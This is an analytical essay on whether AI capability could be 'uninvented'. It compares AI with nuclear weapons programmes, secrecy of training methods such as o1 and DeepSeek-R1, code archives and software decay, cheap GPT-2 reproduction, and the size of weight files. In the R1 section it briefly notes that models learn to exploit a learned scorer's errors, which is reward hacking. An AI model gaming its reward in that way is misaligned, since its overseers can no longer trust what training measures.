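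This is strong evidence that designing a simple bomb on paper does not require an apprenticeship with bomb designers. But the physicists never had to obtain or machine plutonium, cast the explosives, make the detonators fire together or test the finished weapon. These tasks had caused most of the trouble at Los Alamos and in Britain. The specialists also spared them the failed experiments and misleading measurements that a real programme would have had to sort out. The experiment therefore weakens the claim that design needs tacit knowledge more than it weakens the claim that production does.

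A new programme can also buy equipment that earlier ones had to invent. From the 1970s onwards, Iraq acquired furnaces for casting uranium, a press suitable for shaping explosives, high-speed cameras and relevant computer programs. It still had no finished design when the Gulf War ended the effort in 1991, and MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a shortage of skilled people. The shortage contributed, but Israel had also bombed the reactor that might have supplied Iraq's plutonium, and enriching uranium proved difficult in itself.

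MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledged that a new programme could avoid many dead ends, because everyone now knows that the bomb is possible and which basic designs work. They added that civilian nuclear engineers handle the same metals and calculate the behaviour of neutrons, so those skills would survive the end of weapons work. In their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they conceded that people willing to take short cuts might make a crude device fairly quickly.

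This mixed record best fits Dennis's conclusion that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably make a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it. Even the cases that favour the uninvention argument support only this conclusion, since the Soviet Union, Britain and Pakistan all eventually built nuclear weapons. A delay of several years could still matter a great deal, because it could give other countries time to detect the work and respond.

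### What happened when testing stopped

The United States began a partial trial of the theory in 1992, when it stopped explosive nuclear tests. It kept its warheads and laboratories, but designers could no longer check their judgement against a real explosion. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) wrote that the scientists who had stayed were using simulations to train successors for work on weapons that neither group could test. He added that even a new glue in an ageing warhead could alarm a design team.

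Benjamin Sims, a researcher at Los Alamos, argued in a 2007 reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi that knowledge had changed during the moratorium instead of vanishing. He thought they had focused too much on the designers, when people in many specialties each held part of the knowledge needed for a working weapon. In his view, losing one group's skills would damage that knowledge without erasing it, and the other groups could develop new ways to judge whether a warhead would work.

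Testing skills fared worse. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes how a 1993 presidential directive required the US government to remain able to carry out a test within two to three years. Staff held exercises and kept a list of retired specialists to call on. Even so, a retired Los Alamos manager wrote in 2016 that the country had "essentially no test readiness" and would have to reinvent the process. A 2021 study found that the teams had dispersed and much of the equipment had fallen into disuse.

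Sims's reply therefore holds for the knowledge that people continued to use, but the uninvention argument is more convincing about the practice they gave up. Preserving the knowledge in use was also expensive. Ritchie cites a later study by Sims and Christopher Henke that describes the massive investment in keeping the warheads essentially unchanged. A country that had disarmed would have little reason to spend that money, so the American experience cannot show how much knowledge would survive without it.

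### Taking apart the whole system

Ritchie, a political scientist, extends the argument beyond tacit knowledge. He treats a nuclear weapons programme as a system with four kinds of parts:

- materials, including factories, equipment and uranium
- competencies, or what people know how to do
- institutions, such as laboratories and military commands
- meanings, the shared beliefs that make the weapons seem necessary or legitimate

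The system works only while people maintain these parts and the links between them. Ritchie, following the researcher Zahar Koretsky, calls it weak decline when a country stops making or using the weapons but the parts survive. The country can then start again fairly easily. In strong decline, the parts have decayed or gone, so reconnecting them is very hard.

The United States let its nuclear weapons programme decay in the 1990s without intending to disarm. After the Soviet Union collapsed, nuclear weapons seemed less important and officers saw less of a future in nuclear careers. The Pentagon eliminated the post of the defence secretary's main adviser on nuclear weapons. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado closed, which left the government little choice but to stop making the W88 warhead, and officials estimated that moving the plant's work elsewhere would take at least 12 years. Congress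 became alarmed and commissioned studies of the loss of expertise, and the government paid to repair the system. This shows that a large programme can decay through neglect, but a rich state can halt the decay if it notices in time and still wants the weapons.

Ritchie argues that neglect would not be enough for a country that does want to disarm, and that such a country would need new institutions to manage the dismantling. After the Cold War, American programmes funded civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists, and Russia removed weapons material by diluting uranium from retired warheads into fuel for American power stations.

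The meanings people attach to nuclear weapons affect whether anyone will try to bring the weapons back. Ritchie quotes MacKenzie, who imagines a world without car factories, petrol or roads, where nobody alive has ever driven and everyone is content with some other form of transport. Libraries might still hold manuals on motor mechanics, but in a sense people would have uninvented the car. The example depends largely on that contentment, because people who wanted cars would start reading the manuals.

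Ritchie acknowledges that this part of his case is speculative, because no established nuclear power has disarmed. He expects that a disarmed state could probably rearm if it were willing to accept any cost and delay. How long it took would depend on what the state wanted to build. A simple fission bomb for an aircraft would be much easier to redevelop than a small hydrogen warhead for a long-range missile, especially if the country still had a nuclear power industry.

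## Ideas: published methods and trade secrets

Unlike weapons designers, who have worked in secret since the 1940s, AI researchers have published most of the methods behind today's systems, so those methods are unlikely to be lost through neglect. Companies can still withhold unpublished methods, and the leading ones have become more secretive about their newest work.

### Four ideas and who has them

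Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and nearly all leading language models still use some version of it. During training, a transformer can process all the words in a passage at once, relating each word to the earlier ones, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how far a model's error will fall as developers add weights, data and computation. Developers fit them to small training runs and use them to plan large ones. OpenAI published an influential set in 2020, which implied that developers should prioritise adding weights over data. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that the two should grow together, and the corrected rule is named after their test model, Chinchilla.

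A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, which makes a large model cheaper to train and run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token.

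The newest of the four is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely.

All four are public in outline, but companies keep many of the details to themselves:

| Who knows | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who reads the papers | The transformer, scaling laws, mixture-of-experts, a working recipe for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Papers, and open models that use the methods |
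| Probably several companies | How to run that reinforcement learning with much larger budgets and on longer tasks | Several companies sell models with these abilities and publish few details |
| Possibly one company | The exact method behind OpenAI's o1, results that Google DeepMind is holding back | Announcements, and remarks by staff |

The lower two rows are partly guesswork. Two companies could know the same trick and each believe that no other company does, and no outsider could correct them.

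### How ideas leave a company

American law gives companies some protection for methods they keep secret. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a trade secret must be valuable because it is not generally known, and its owner must take reasonable precautions to protect it. Anything outsiders can readily work out does not qualify. The law also lets competitors discover the same method independently.

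Some companies publish their methods. A paper usually describes one method, while the technical report that accompanies an open-weight model may describe many and explain how they work together. DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes training the model on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported with 30.8 million for a Meta model of similar or lower ability, and attributes part of the difference to methods that DeepSeek had published. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but other developers can try the methods themselves.

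Staff also take ideas with them when they change jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a survey in which a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs within a year. That survey covers the whole job market, so turnover at the frontier companies may differ. A departing engineer can't easily memorise a file of weights, but may need only a sentence to explain which change made training work. Scher (2026) similarly argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that algorithmic secrets are hard to secure because they are often small pieces of knowledge.

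Competitors can learn from a working product that a problem has a solution, even when nobody explains the method. They can then spend money on it with less fear of wasting it. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that a new nuclear programme would have the same advantage.

### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, while its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI attributed the gain to large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's "chain of thought", the text it produces while working. It also reported that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each problem.

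The announcement left out the algorithm, the training problems and how OpenAI scored the attempts. OpenAI also hid the full chains of thought from users and showed them a summary instead, citing competitive advantage among other reasons.

DeepSeek published its own method about four months later, in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025).

| | OpenAI on o1 | DeepSeek on R1 |
|---|---|---|
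| General approach | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought | The same |
| Starting model | Not named | DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| Algorithm | Withheld | Published, with its formula |
| Scoring of attempts | Withheld | Published |
| Chains of thought | A few samples | Visible to anyone who runs the model |
| Weights | Withheld | Published |

DeepSeek's algorithm is simple enough to describe in a paragraph. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case. A program gives each answer a reward, r, for being correct and for using the right format. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

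Advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If all 16 answers use the right format and 4 of them earn an extra point for being correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, within limits that prevent the model from changing too much at once. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

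DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, in this way without showing it any worked solutions. According to the revised paper of January 2026, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, slightly above the score OpenAI had reported for o1. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of readable examples and alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary training on selected answers.

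The paper also describes mistakes that other developers can avoid. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to score the reasoning tasks, because models learn to exploit such a scorer's errors. For general questions, where no program can check the answer, it used one only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. The revised paper includes settings such as the size of each adjustment to the model, so another team has much less to find out by trial and error.

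OpenAI's secrecy therefore protected a working method for about four months after the announcement, plus however long OpenAI had used it privately. DeepSeek may not have needed much help from the announcement, because its researchers had published the algorithm in early 2024, before o1 appeared. The announcement may have persuaded them to use it on a larger scale, but outsiders can't tell whether they had already decided to.

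### What it takes to find an idea

If useful ideas came only from enormous experiments, a government could slow their discovery by limiting access to chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested whether useful ideas require such experiments by listing 36 innovations used in the main training stage of Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the computation in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

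About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or within the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The transformer's inventors used a single machine with less than a tenth of one H100's speed. All their experiments together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/25,000 of the computation in the main stage of the Olmo run. Another nine innovations only rearranged calculations to run faster without changing the result, so they took almost no computation in total. Some still needed thousands of chips for a short test.

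The eight-chip figure is uncertain because Barnett's list is incomplete. It gives the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 13 of those 23 fall below eight H100s. The 13 with no hardware figure include all five of DeepSeek's own methods and the Chinchilla scaling laws, some of which took far more computation than the transformer. The list also leaves out failed experiments, closed models and post-training. But researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully. Barnett concluded that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though he found that the experiments are getting bigger. If the trend continues, the typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028.

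A small experiment may also fail to show how valuable an idea is. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs, the design many language models used before 2017. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high error level, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gave a gap of about 350 times.

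Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the Chinchilla correction gave a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Together, the two changes made up 88% of the progress they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most other improvements they tested gave less than a twofold gain, which did not grow with model size. These estimates are extrapolated far beyond the data, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, about a thousandth as many as the larger Olmo model. A small error in the slope would change the 2023 figure considerably.

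These two studies are compatible. The transformer took little computing power to invent, but nobody could know its full value until developers had trained much larger models. A strict cap on chips might therefore slow the search for new ideas more than Barnett's count suggests, because researchers would struggle to tell which successes in small experiments were worth pursuing. The cap would not have this effect on ideas already proven at scale, since anyone who reads the paper learns the result without repeating the experiment.

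### Earlier attempts to withhold ideas

Nuclear physicists began censoring themselves before their governments required it. In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish measurements that would help someone plan a chain reaction, but a group in Paris published theirs that spring. American physicists tried again in 1940, with more success. Journals sent papers on uranium to a committee organised by the physicist Gregory Breit, and authors agreed to hold back the sensitive ones. Louis Turner's 1940 paper on a possible way to make plutonium was not published until 1946.

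This kept important results out of the journals for about five years, until the American government published an outline of the bomb project in August 1945. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission. He took this as a sign of secret bomb research and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

After the war, Congress made secrecy the default for nuclear weapon design. Under the Atomic Energy Act, such information is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it. Scher cites this as a precedent for restricting the spread of AI research. The law had mixed results with the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out the main principle in 1951. The American public could not read a detailed account for 28 years, until *The Progressive* magazine printed one in 1979 after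 the government dropped a lawsuit to stop it. But the Soviet Union, the most important rival, tested a bomb based on the same principle in 1955, only four years after Teller and Ulam's work.

Governments had less success with cryptography. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found essentially the method that became known as RSA. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, but three researchers at MIT rediscovered the method and made it public in 1977. In the United States, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the government to block publication of a patent application. Officials used it in 1978 against a Wisconsin professor's encryption device but withdrew the order within months after protests. Export rules on encryption products lasted until a major relaxation in 2000, but by then foreign programmers had been able to read about the mathematics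 for more than twenty years.

AI methods, like encryption methods, are easy to try once known. A programmer who reads about a new training method can test it that afternoon on a few chips, whereas a foreign physicist who learned the principle of the hydrogen bomb still needed rare materials and large factories.

### How much the leading companies still publish

Google researchers published the transformer, but Google DeepMind is now more cautious about releasing its research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the laboratory had introduced stricter vetting of papers to protect its lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the report, which describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.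 One researcher could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer papers now. The embargo is short compared with atomic secrecy, but longer than the gap between the releases of o1 and R1.

A broader measure also suggests that AI companies are becoming less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the 2025 index added new questions and companies. The index also covers much besides methods. DeepSeek publishes detailed papers, yet it was one of three influential open developers that averaged only 30. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21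 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computation used in its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

Researchers still publish many academic papers, so secrecy is likely concentrated in the work with the most commercial value. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which examined 11 years of papers from five leading conferences, suggests that companies may have become more reluctant to publish work close to products. Some developers still describe large models in detail, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Ultra in 2026.

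Companies could hide more by keeping the models themselves private, which would give competitors no demonstration to learn from. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer when asked what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Interviewees also expected some news to get out through leaks, boasting and the pressure to sell products.

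For now, secrecy seems able to delay the spread of a new method by months, or perhaps a few years if the method is hard to recognise without a very large experiment. Scher estimates that if frontier companies stopped publishing and leaking, outsiders would have only open methods, perhaps several months behind the companies' own. The lag could grow if only those companies had the chips to test ideas at scale and they kept the results private for years. It would probably shrink again whenever a well-funded developer of open models found the same methods.

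Older ideas can no longer be withdrawn. In a later paper, *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse. Ideas that a single company has kept secret are most at risk of being lost. If the company closed and its few experts moved on to other work, a method could disappear, much as the recipe for Greek fire did. But any competitor with enough chips and a reason to look could probably find another way to get the same result.

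## Code: mirrors, archives and software that stops running

A published method can't train a model until someone turns it into a program, and that program needs a lot of other software. Most of this software is public, with so many copies in so many countries that no owner or government could delete them all. Old code is more likely to become useless than to be deleted, because a program may stop running if nobody updates it when the software and chips it depends on change.

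### The software under a training run

Software is open source if its owner publishes the text that programmers write, called source code, and lets anyone use, change and share it. The owner of proprietary software usually keeps the source code private and hands out, at most, a finished version that a computer can run. A training run on Nvidia chips needs both kinds:

| Part | Job | Examples | Status |
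|---|---|---|---|
| Training program | Defines the model and repeats the training loop | Olmo's code, Nvidia's Megatron-LM, frontier companies' own programs | First two open, companies' programs mostly private |
| Framework | Breaks the mathematics into steps and calculates how to adjust each weight | PyTorch, Google's JAX | Open |
| Compilers | Translate programs into instructions for the chip | Triton, Nvidia's CUDA compiler | Triton open, Nvidia's proprietary |
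| Mathematical libraries | Multiply large grids of numbers quickly | cuBLAS, cuDNN | Proprietary |
| Communication library | Passes numbers between chips | NCCL | Open |
| Driver and firmware | Let the operating system control the chip | Nvidia's driver | Partly open |
| Operating system | Runs each machine | Linux | Open |
| Cluster tools | Divide the machines among jobs | Slurm, Kubernetes | Open |

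The proprietary parts are mostly the ones closest to the chip. In 2022 Nvidia published the source code for the part of its driver that runs inside Linux, but kept the firmware and the rest of the driver closed. AMD, its main rival, publishes most of the equivalent software for its chips, although fewer developers train large models on them.

Nvidia gives away compiled copies of its proprietary libraries, and the usual command for installing PyTorch on Linux downloads them. Anyone who has these files can keep using them with the chips they support, but adapting them to other chips is very hard without the source code. If Nvidia stopped releasing software, the chips now in data centres would still work with the versions people already have, but a new generation of Nvidia chips would not work without a new driver.

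Open software can also depend on one company. Nvidia bought SchedMD, which develops Slurm, in December 2025. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report, describes worries among AI specialists about their future access to Slurm. Nvidia has promised to keep the software open. Slurm's licence lets other programmers continue developing the existing code, but they would have to do so without the people who know it best.

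### How copies multiply

Most programmers keep their work in Git, a free program that records every change to a project. Copying a project with Git is called cloning, and a normal clone includes the project's full history. Someone who cloned PyTorch yesterday could restore all its past versions if the original disappeared tomorrow. Git also gives each version an identifier calculated from its contents and history, so two people can compare identifiers to check that their copies match. A clone leaves out the discussions and bug reports on the project's website, which often explain why the programmers made particular choices.

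Programmers usually install Python software from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. Universities and companies run mirrors, or copies, of PyPI, partly because downloading from a nearby server is faster. Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Chinese company Alibaba run large ones. A mirror that updates automatically may copy deletions too, so it protects better against a broken server than against a deliberate removal.

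Archives offer better protection against deletion because they keep what the original site has dropped. The largest for source code is Software Heritage, a non-profit project that the French research institute Inria launched in 2016. *Software Pillar of Open Science* (Di Cosmo, 2025) describes how its programs collect code from GitHub, PyPI and other sites, convert it to a common format and store identical files only once. Software Heritage says that some of the sites it copied no longer exist. The archive takes up about two petabytes, or roughly a hundred large hard drives. Other institutions hold mirrors of it, including a new one in Spain (Software Heritage, *Roberto Di Cosmo on software sovereignty*).

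GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, took a snapshot of its active public projects on 2 February 2020 and stored it that July in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, a group of Norwegian islands in the Arctic. The snapshot is on photographic film, mostly as tiny patterns of dots that a camera can read, and GitHub expects the film to last a thousand years. The archive, called the Arctic Code Vault, holds one version of each project, without its history. By GitHub's selection rules, it should include PyTorch and OpenAI's code for GPT-2, but the snapshot predates GPT-3 and everything after it.

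AI developers also share their work through model hubs, which hold datasets and weights as well as code. The largest is Hugging Face, an American company. Users in China can't normally reach it, and many instead use ModelScope, which Alibaba launched in 2022, or unofficial mirrors of Hugging Face.

| Collection | Contents | Size | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Heritage | Source code and its history | 28 billion files, from over 421 million projects | March 2026 for files, end of 2025 for projects |
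| Arctic Code Vault | One version of each active public GitHub project | 21 terabytes on 186 reels of film | February 2020 |
| PyPI | Python software ready to install | More than 20 terabytes | 2024 |
| Hugging Face | Models, datasets and applications | More than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets | September 2026 |
| ModelScope | Models, datasets and applications | More than 70,000 models | June 2025 |

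### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In its announcement, Nvidia promised that the hub would stay open to every model developer and keep supporting rival chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the sale still needed regulators' approval. NDTV reports that US Department of Justice officials have asked whether the deal would let Nvidia gain control of a fundamental distribution point for AI.

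The agreement has so far not changed who can download what. If regulators approve it, Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, will also run the largest model hub. It already controls the proprietary software for its chips and employs Slurm's main developers. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) cites commenters who fear that Nvidia could make models on the hub run fastest on its own hardware.

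The deal would also make it simpler for the US government to restrict AI, because it could order a single company to limit chips, drivers and downloads. This would be a modest change, since Hugging Face already has to obey American law. Neither company could recall the copies that the hub's 18 million users have downloaded.

Nvidia's promise of openness may depend on who runs the company. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who made the promise, resigned in November, and the board reinstated him later that month. While he was gone, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company would keep fighting for open-source AI, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*.

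### Three attempts to remove code

In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, released DeCSS, a small program that unlocked the films on DVDs. Film studios sued *2600*, a hacker magazine that had posted the program on its website, and in August 2000 a judge in New York banned the magazine from posting the code or linking to it. By then hundreds of other sites had copies, many of them abroad. People printed the code on T-shirts, and one programmer encoded a version of it as a very large prime number. In 2004 a California court lifted a separate ban because so many people had the code that it was no longer a trade secret. VideoLAN, a project based in France, still distributes software that unlocks DVDs.

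On 23 October 2020, GitHub took down the main public copy of youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, and 17 other copies after the Recording Industry Association of America complained that the program bypassed YouTube's protection for music videos. The project's own website still offered the program, and users uploaded new copies to GitHub and elsewhere. GitHub restored the main copy on 16 November, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, defended the project and a developer removed some tests that referred to copyrighted songs.

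Those copies would soon have stopped working if nobody had maintained them. YouTube often changes its website, which breaks programs that read its pages until someone updates them. When work on youtube-dl slowed in 2021, many users switched to yt-dlp, a version that other programmers kept up to date.

Tornado Cash is a set of programs that mix many people's cryptocurrency to make payments hard to trace. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it on 8 August 2022, alleging that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. GitHub removed the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts. Later that month Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who had used the code in his teaching, put copies back on GitHub. In September the Treasury said that the sanctions did not stop Americans from copying or discussing the code, and GitHub restored the originals, at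 first as read-only copies. The programs kept running throughout on Ethereum, a network of thousands of computers, where nobody could delete them.

The sanctions affected people more than code. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency, found that the money going into Tornado Cash fell by about two thirds in the month after they were imposed. Dutch police arrested one of the developers within days, and a court later sentenced him to more than five years in prison. An American appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Even if a government could not erase an AI training program, it might similarly deter people from using or maintaining it, especially if they also needed chips that inspectors could find.

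All three programs were already public and popular when someone tried to remove them, so they show only that public, popular code is very hard to delete. An abandoned project may have just one copy. The leading AI companies keep their training code private, on machines they control. A company could probably delete its own code, by choice or on a government's order, if nobody had leaked or stolen a copy.

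### How preserved code stops working

It is easier to preserve a program than to keep it working. In 2019 OpenAI published a small program for running GPT-2, and anyone can still download it. The program needs version 1.12 of TensorFlow, Google's older framework, and uses a component that Google removed from TensorFlow 2.0 later that year. PyPI still has version 1.12, but it works only with versions of Python that its developers no longer maintain. Someone who follows the original instructions on a new computer will therefore get an error. An experienced programmer could install the old versions or rewrite the few lines that fail.

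A missing dependency can stop a program even when its own code is unchanged. In March 2016 a programmer withdrew left-pad, an 11-line package, from npm, the main index of JavaScript packages. Thousands of projects relied on it, many without their developers' knowledge, and attempts to install them began to fail. Copies of left-pad existed all over the world, but the installation programs looked for it only on npm, which restored it about two hours later.

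Chips cause a similar problem as they age. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chip, which went on sale in 2017. CUDA 13, the version of Nvidia's programming tools released in August 2025, can no longer compile programs for the V100. Owners can keep using the chip with older tools, an older driver and a version of PyTorch that works with both. Old software can also fail on new chips. A prebuilt copy of PyTorch from early 2020 will usually fail on an H100, which came out more than two years later.

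Sheeba Samuel and Daniel Mietchen measured how often published research code still runs in *Computational Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks from Biomedical Publications* (2024). A Jupyter notebook is a document that combines code with its results and an explanation. They collected 27,271 notebooks linked to biomedical papers and tried to rerun those written in Python that came with a list of the software they needed:

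| Stage | Notebooks | Share of those tried |
|---|---|---|
| Tried | 15,817 | 100% |
| All the listed software installed | 10,388 | 66% |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 | 8% |
| Gave the same results as before | 879 | 6% |

Missing packages and data files were common causes of failure. These rates exaggerate the effect of age, because some of the notebooks probably never worked on any computer but the author's. A program reran the notebooks, and a person who spent an afternoon on each one would have got many more to run. Research code also gets much less testing than software with many users, such as PyTorch.

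Even simple automatic repairs can get some broken code to run. Ana Trisovic and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study on Research Code Quality and Execution* (2022), tested more than 9,000 files in R, a programming language for statistics. Only 26% ran at first, but 44% ran after a program corrected common faults, such as references to folders on the author's own computer.

### Containers, emulators and AI repairs

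Programmers can prevent some of these failures by storing a program in a container, which bundles it with the exact versions of the other software it needs. They have to build the container while the program still works. A container prevents errors from missing packages and changed interfaces, but it still uses the driver on the machine where it runs, so someone who opens one in twenty years will need a chip and driver compatible with the software inside.

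An emulator can replace a missing machine by imitating it in software. People use emulators to play 1980s console games on modern laptops, which works well because a laptop is much faster than the old console. Researchers have also written simulators of Nvidia chips, but these run many thousands of times slower than the chips themselves. They would be useful for checking a small calculation but far too slow to train a large model.

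AI coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, have made broken software much easier to repair. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a test from Princeton University, measures whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. At the hardest level, where the agent has to work out what software to install and how to run the code, the best agent completed 21% of tasks when the test came out. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the test's creators, declared it solved after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95%, a score that included manual corrections to the marking.

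The test uses papers whose code somebody had already shown to work, so it doesn't show how often agents could rescue code with lost data or undocumented parts. But many of the failures that Samuel and Mietchen found are of a kind that agents now fix routinely. A restraint on AI that relied on old software becoming unusable would therefore be weaker than it would have been a few years ago. Someone could save a coding model with open weights alongside the old programs and use it to repair them, as long as they had a computer that could still run the model.

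### Reproducing GPT-2

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes small programs to teach people how language models work. Several of them train models like GPT-2, whose largest version had about 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI described its method and eventually released all the weights, but it never published the training code, so Karpathy and others had to write their own.

*Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how, in May 2024, Karpathy's program llm.c could train the smallest version of GPT-2 in an hour and a half on one rented machine. The program has about 4,000 lines of code. His later program, nanochat, covers more of the work, from splitting text into tokens to chatting with the finished model. It had about 8,000 lines when it launched in October 2025, according to Willison's *nanochat*. A four-hour training run cost about $100, and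 a run long enough to beat the largest GPT-2 took about 12 hours and cost nearly $300.

The price then fell quickly:

| Date | Hardware | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, original GPT-2 | 32 Google TPU v3 chips | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| October 2025 | 8 H100s | 12 hours | $290 |
| January 2026 | 8 H100s | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| Early March 2026 | 8 H100s | 2.02 hours | $48 |

The first figure is Karpathy's estimate, quoted in Willison (2026), for 32 chips running for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour. The later figures assume about $24 an hour for a machine with eight H100s. *train your own chatgpt*, a guide from the software company Apidog, gives a still faster record of 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40, roughly a thousandth of the original price.

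"Beating GPT-2" means scoring higher on average across 22 tests, so the new model may still be worse at some things. The price excludes the time that Karpathy and other contributors spent on development and failed experiments. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy attributes the savings to better hardware, software, algorithms and data, so someone with only the code would lose some of those savings. For example, language models helped select the educational web pages in the training text he used in January.

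The code contains a lot of know-how that only a few specialists once had. nanochat has one main setting, the number of layers in the model, and the program works out the others, including how much to adjust the weights at each step. A beginner can therefore use good settings without knowing how anyone found them, much as new users of PCR machines no longer need exceptional manual skill. Some recent improvements to nanochat came from AI agents. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, mentions speed-ups to nanochat as anecdotal evidence that agents can accelerate AI research.

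These line counts exclude the software that the programs depend on. nanochat needs PyTorch, which has well over a million lines. llm.c doesn't use PyTorch or Python, but it still needs Nvidia's compiler and libraries. In February 2026 Karpathy released microgpt, about 200 lines of Python that train a tiny model without additional libraries or special chips. It would be far too slow to reproduce GPT-2. A programmer who had only microgpt would know the basic method but would have to rebuild the software that makes training fast enough to be practical.

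nanochat also runs on a single machine, while frontier companies train on many thousands of chips. Their programs have to divide a model among those chips and keep going when some of them fail. Megatron-LM and the Olmo code do much of this in public, so a newcomer would not have to start from nothing. But public archives don't hold the companies' own versions, or any improvements in them that the companies have never shared.

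## Weights: copying, theft and deletion

Using a finished model doesn't require the companies' private training programs, because the weights already contain the results of training. No other layer holds so much of the capability in so little space. The larger Olmo 3 model's weights take up less than 0.3% of the space of the text used to train the smaller model.

### How large the file is and how fast it copies

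The size of the file follows from two numbers:

File size = number of weights × bytes per weight

The largest open-weight models come from Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the documentation page for a model released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which the model uses 104 billion for any one token. At two bytes each, the weights would fill 5.6 terabytes, but Moonshot trained the model to work with four-bit weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes. The format also stores one extra byte for every 32 weights to set their scale, which raises the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The published files come to 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), probably because some parts use longer numbers. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett put the top open models at around 1 terabyte, so the largest are now somewhat bigger.

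Copying time is the file size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. The table assumes a speed of one billion bits per second, which a good office or home connection can reach, and a hard drive price of $30 per terabyte.

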